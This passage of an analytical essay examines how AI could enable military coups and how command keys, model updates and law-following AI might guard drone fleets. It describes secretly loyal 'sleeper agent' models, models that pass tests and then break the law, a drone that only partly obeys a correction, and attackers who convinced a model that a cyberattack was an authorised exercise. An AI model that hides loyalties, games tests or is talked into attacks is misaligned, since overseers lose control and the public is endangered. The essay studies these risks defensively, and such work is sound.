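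Force may also not be enough to govern. Davidson mentioned military rulers in Ghana who handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied. He thinks AI would weaken this check by replacing people who refuse to cooperate, but that would require automating the whole economy, not just the army. Until then, the technicians and fuel crews who keep a drone fleet flying could refuse to work.

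*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that part of this danger is now closer because models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos reduce the number of people needed to cause disruption at a decisive moment. Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave selected companies access so that they could repair their own systems. The post calls this sensible but raises the concern that it lets a private company decide who can defend themselves.

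That argument is more convincing about disruption than about command. Breaking into civilian networks could delay a government's response to a coup, but a plotter would still have to get past the drones' signature checks to fly them.

### Dividing control of the machines

Forethought's proposals for military AI include two ways to stop one person from commanding too many machines. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general would have to go through them. Alternatively, commanding a large group could require approval from several people, possibly with a court able to veto.

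In the model fleet, 20 captains could each command 50 drones, and each drone would accept orders only from its own captain. A general who wanted all 1,000 drones would need all 20 captains to agree. But a usurper who ran the certificate authority could issue 20 new captain certificates to that general. Dividing command therefore gives little protection unless the power to issue certificates is divided too.

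The researchers also recommend a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. It would work like the key that can only suspend the drones, and an enemy could likewise use it. More tentatively, they suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, with an exception for foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. A usurper would have an obvious reason to claim that the exception applied.

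Another proposal is to buy military AI from several suppliers, who in turn use models from different AI developers. If three suppliers each provided a third of the hypothetical 1,000-drone fleet and one had corrupted its machines, that supplier would control about 333 drones. Forethought expects that one corrupt supplier could not carry out a coup under this arrangement. Davidson's remark about the loyal 10 per cent suggests that it might succeed if the other 667 drones did nothing. To prevent this, those drones would have to recognise that a coup was under way and resist it.

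The researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because removing some of them would require other people's consent, and partly because many potential plotters act only when they see an easy opportunity.

### Should a machine judge whether an order is lawful?

In 2016, General Dündar noticed that a genuine message from headquarters was irregular. A drone that checks only signatures could not have noticed this. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders. It calls agents without this constraint "AI henchmen". A human official who breaks the law may go to prison or face a lawsuit, while an AI henchman's main reason to obey the law would be to keep its boss out of trouble. The paper would exclude AI from certain government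 roles unless its developers could demonstrate that it rigorously followed the law.

Older proposals required programmers to translate laws into code, but current models can read the laws directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, whereas the company's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Exam questions include the facts, but during a coup a drone would have to work out whether a president had really resigned, perhaps from messages the usurper had written.

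An enemy can also deceive a model that weighs context. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites a cyberattack on about 30 organisations, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025. State-linked attackers had convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of the attack. Oktenli concludes that a mechanism outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware, should decide whether the model may act.

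A mechanism that checks only signatures cannot be persuaded to make an exception, but it will approve a usurper's signed orders. A drone could require both a valid signature and an AI model's approval, so that the model could veto an order but never authorise one by itself. The likely results below are inferred.

| Order | Signature check only | AI legal judgement only | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
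| Lawful and properly signed | Accepted | Usually accepted | Usually accepted |
| Enemy forgery with a convincing story | Rejected | Possibly accepted | Rejected |
| Usurper's signed order, plainly irregular | Accepted | Probably rejected | Probably rejected |
| Usurper's signed order with a convincing legal case | Accepted | Possibly accepted | Possibly accepted |

With this combination, the AI would refuse some lawful orders. If the fleet received 50,000 lawful orders a year and the AI wrongly refused one in 1,000, commanders would face 50 refusals a year, possibly for decades before the first coup. They would want a way to override the AI. If headquarters could sign the override, a usurper there could use it too, but getting a signature from outside might take too long in combat.

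Oktenli advises matching a machine's freedom to the harm it could do, which suggests a compromise. Routine flights could go ahead on a signature alone, while an order to fire inside the country would need outside approval. He also wants machines to stop when authorisation for a high-stakes action does not arrive in time. That prevents unauthorised strikes, but if most of the fleet stops during a coup, the 10 per cent loyal to the plotter may face no opposition.

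If every drone runs the same model, an argument that fools the model can fool every drone at once. Suppose a false legal argument has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one commander. The chance of it fooling at least six of ten independent commanders is about one in 7,000. If it has the same 10 per cent chance of fooling the model, it has a 10 per cent chance of fooling all the drones. A usurper with a copy of the model could also keep rewriting the argument in private until it worked.

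#### Whose interpretation counts?

Sometimes the machine has no settled law to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues consider, as one option, having an AI predict how a court would rule, but they note that many rules binding the executive will probably never reach a court. They also ask whether the AI should refuse to follow a president's interpretation of the law, since American presidents can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch.

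If a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government AI, that judge would become a target for pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three district judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear such disputes first. This would help against one corrupt or mistaken judge, but not against a usurper who had replaced the judges. Designers could tell the drones to ignore judges appointed after a crisis began, but someone would have to declare when it began.

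When a parliament and a president both claim command, human officers can wait, consult each other and disagree. AI systems that all run the same model would probably all take the same side, based on a choice their designers made years earlier.

### A second root of control

If a drone uses AI to interpret orders, its root key and its AI model both determine which orders it follows. Suppose a usurper sends the example fleet an update that trains the drones' AI models to treat the new regime as lawful. The custodians of the recovery key later install a new root key in 792 of the drones. When the loyal commander sends an order, those drones verify its signature but reject it as illegal.

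A lawful government would therefore have to recover control over several things besides command keys:

- the key that signs new versions of the model
- the staff, data and computers used to train it
- the standing instructions and reference files it reads, such as a list of current office-holders

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how someone could mislead a military AI without changing any of these. Planted intelligence, false sensor readings or hidden instructions in a document could change how the AI interprets a genuine order.

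The simplest protection against a hostile update is to treat the model as part of the firmware. The root replacement designs that keep a recovery key safe from the operational office could then protect the model too. But a model is much larger than a key. One GPS satellite could send a new root key in about two hours, while a 10-gigabyte model would take more than 10,000 years at the same rate.

Each drone could instead keep an old, trusted copy in memory that nobody can overwrite. A recovery message would then only need to contain an instruction to start that copy, or a 32-byte digest of a newer copy that technicians would deliver. The old copy might be years out of date, so it might fly the drone less well or not account for recent changes in the law.

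Forethought recommends taking a digest of every model straight after training and storing it in several safe places. Comparing a drone's model with the stored digest would show whether anyone had changed the file, but not whether the model was trained honestly or whether the drone later received false information.

After a recovery, the custodians would also need to check that the drones followed orders. Sahoo warns that an AI may accept a correction and then plan around it. In a hypothetical example, a commander tells a surveillance drone to disregard a false target, and the drone shifts only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from it. Sahoo proposes measuring the change in behaviour as a share of the intended change, and sending small test corrections that look like routine commands. The loyal commander could use such tests to find drones that had the new root key but were still running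 the usurper's model.

### Loyalties that tests may miss

A secretly loyal drone could pass all these checks, because it would behave normally until someone gave it a particular signal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite laboratory demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. As of April 2025, they considered such deception basic and easy to discover, but expected better AI to make it harder to detect.

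They worry most about the head of an AI company, who could replace human developers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty to its successor, until one was deployed in the armed forces. If a drone's trusted copy was made after that, the copy would contain the secret loyalty too, so restoring the drone from it would not remove the loyalty.

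The researchers recommend that independent auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that produced it. They also want companies to divide development among separate teams and protect it from their most senior executives. These measures would help only if the auditors understood the technology about as well as the companies did.

Law-following AI needs the same scrutiny. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns of "performative compliance", where a model obeys the law during tests and breaks it when supervision weakens. Experiments have shown that some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. The paper therefore recommends tests that compare a model's behaviour across situations, and continued monitoring after deployment.

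A force could also keep an approved model from a second supplier in reserve. If it came to distrust the first supplier, it could switch models without having to find the hidden loyalty, provided the two suppliers had not built on the same underlying model.

### What the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic revealed

Whether a supplier could change or withdraw a military model became a legal question in 2026. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its model Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's services, with a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued on 9 March.

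The Pentagon told the court that Anthropic might disable its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the department feared Anthropic would do so if it thought the military had crossed the company's red lines.

Anthropic denied having this power. In April it told an appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified military networks, Newsday reported. According to LLMBase's summary of an earlier filing, updates needed approval from both the government and the cloud provider. Anthropic also said the Pentagon could test models before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

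Both sides were arguing a case. Anthropic's denial covers a model already in service, while the Pentagon also feared changes made before delivery. Testing would have to catch those earlier changes, but a hidden loyalty is designed to pass tests. None of the filings described in these reports alleges that Anthropic had altered or disabled a model in military use.

The military's phase-out of Claude shows how dependent a force can become on an AI system, even without a remote switch. Fortune (2026) reports that Hegseth said the military would stop using Claude "immediately", but allowed six months to avoid disrupting critical operations. At the time, the military was reportedly using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran.

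By late April, a California judge had granted Anthropic interim relief, while a court in Washington had refused to pause the supply chain designation. Anthropic could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

If updates required approval from both the government and the cloud provider, the provider could veto a usurper's updates after a coup. It could also block the lawful government's updates if it sided with the usurper. A supplier might also refuse to help a usurper retrain a model. Forethought values contractual restrictions partly because governments can't change them alone. But the Pentagon dispute shows that a government can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, so the restrictions would last only until the usurper found a more willing supplier.

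### AI in the key infrastructure

Replacing key custodians with AI could also remove people who might refuse a usurper's orders. Published key policies assign people to check requests, approve revocations and activate signing keys, so any claim about the effects of giving those jobs to AI is an inference.

An AI custodian would have advantages over a human one. Nobody could arrest its family or bribe it with money. It could check a request against thousands of records in seconds, and it would still be running at 01:00, when the usurper in the earlier example sent the first update. But it would run on somebody's computers, and whoever controlled its updates could replace its judgement without persuading it.

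Several copies of one model would also be captured together, like officers who obey the same commander. Suppose three copies replace three people in the four-of-seven scheme, and the usurper has a 20 per cent chance of capturing all three copies at once. The usurper's chance of gaining control would then rise from 3.3 to 11.9 per cent. The copies would improve security only if the chance of capturing them were below about 5 per cent.

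AI staff could also make a purge of loyal officers harder to notice. A human team would struggle to invent a separate, plausible reason for revoking each of 2,000 certificates, but an AI system could do it in an afternoon. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the general problem that actions that are harmless when people take them may become damaging at AI's speed and scale. A daily limit on revocations would help if it covered approvals by AI staff as well as automatic ones.

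Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent bodies if somebody asks for help with a coup. An AI system managing command keys could notify parliament and the constitutional court whenever revocations concentrated on one service or rank. A usurper who controlled the model could turn off these alerts, so a separate institution would have to run the alarm on its own copy of the public revocation lists. If AI only checked requests and drafted lists, and people outside a single chain of command activated the signing keys, those people could still refuse.

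### Flaws found faster and patched in a hurry

AI that finds software flaws quickly could help either side. A flaw in the program that checks signatures could let an attacker command a drone without any key, and replacing the keys would not stop this. Forethought therefore wants defenders to use the best AI to secure military systems before others get access to that AI.

Faster discovery of flaws is especially dangerous for a recovery program in permanent memory, because nobody can repair it. An AI model could find a flaw five years after human reviewers missed it, when the program is already in 1,000 drones. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the program very short and having several AI systems search it for flaws before production, but they can't test it with models that don't exist yet.

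Where patching is possible, it can also cause failures. On 17 November 2026, disruptions began on NSANet, the internal network that employees of the National Security Agency use to exchange classified information. The agency supplies keys to the US armed forces. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports that the disruptions lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is quoted there as saying that some systems did not restart as expected after staff patched them. The patches were for PHP, a common programming language.

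The NSA called the event a degradation during "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its mission-critical capabilities were fully operational. Officials denied that a cyberattack was responsible. There is no public indication that the outage affected systems that produce or distribute keys. As of 18 November, it was also unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw, according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. A source in the article said that the network was working again but that managers were staggering employees' arrival because logging in strained it most.

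The outage shows what hurried repairs can do to a well-funded security agency. If AI makes urgent patches more frequent, recovery custodians should expect some official networks to be down for days, and should keep signing equipment that works without them. They would also find it harder to interpret silence. In 1991 the radio news gave Colonel Boldyrev a reason to doubt the rock slide story. An officer who hears that a software patch has cut off the certificate authority may have no such reason, because that explanation will often be true.
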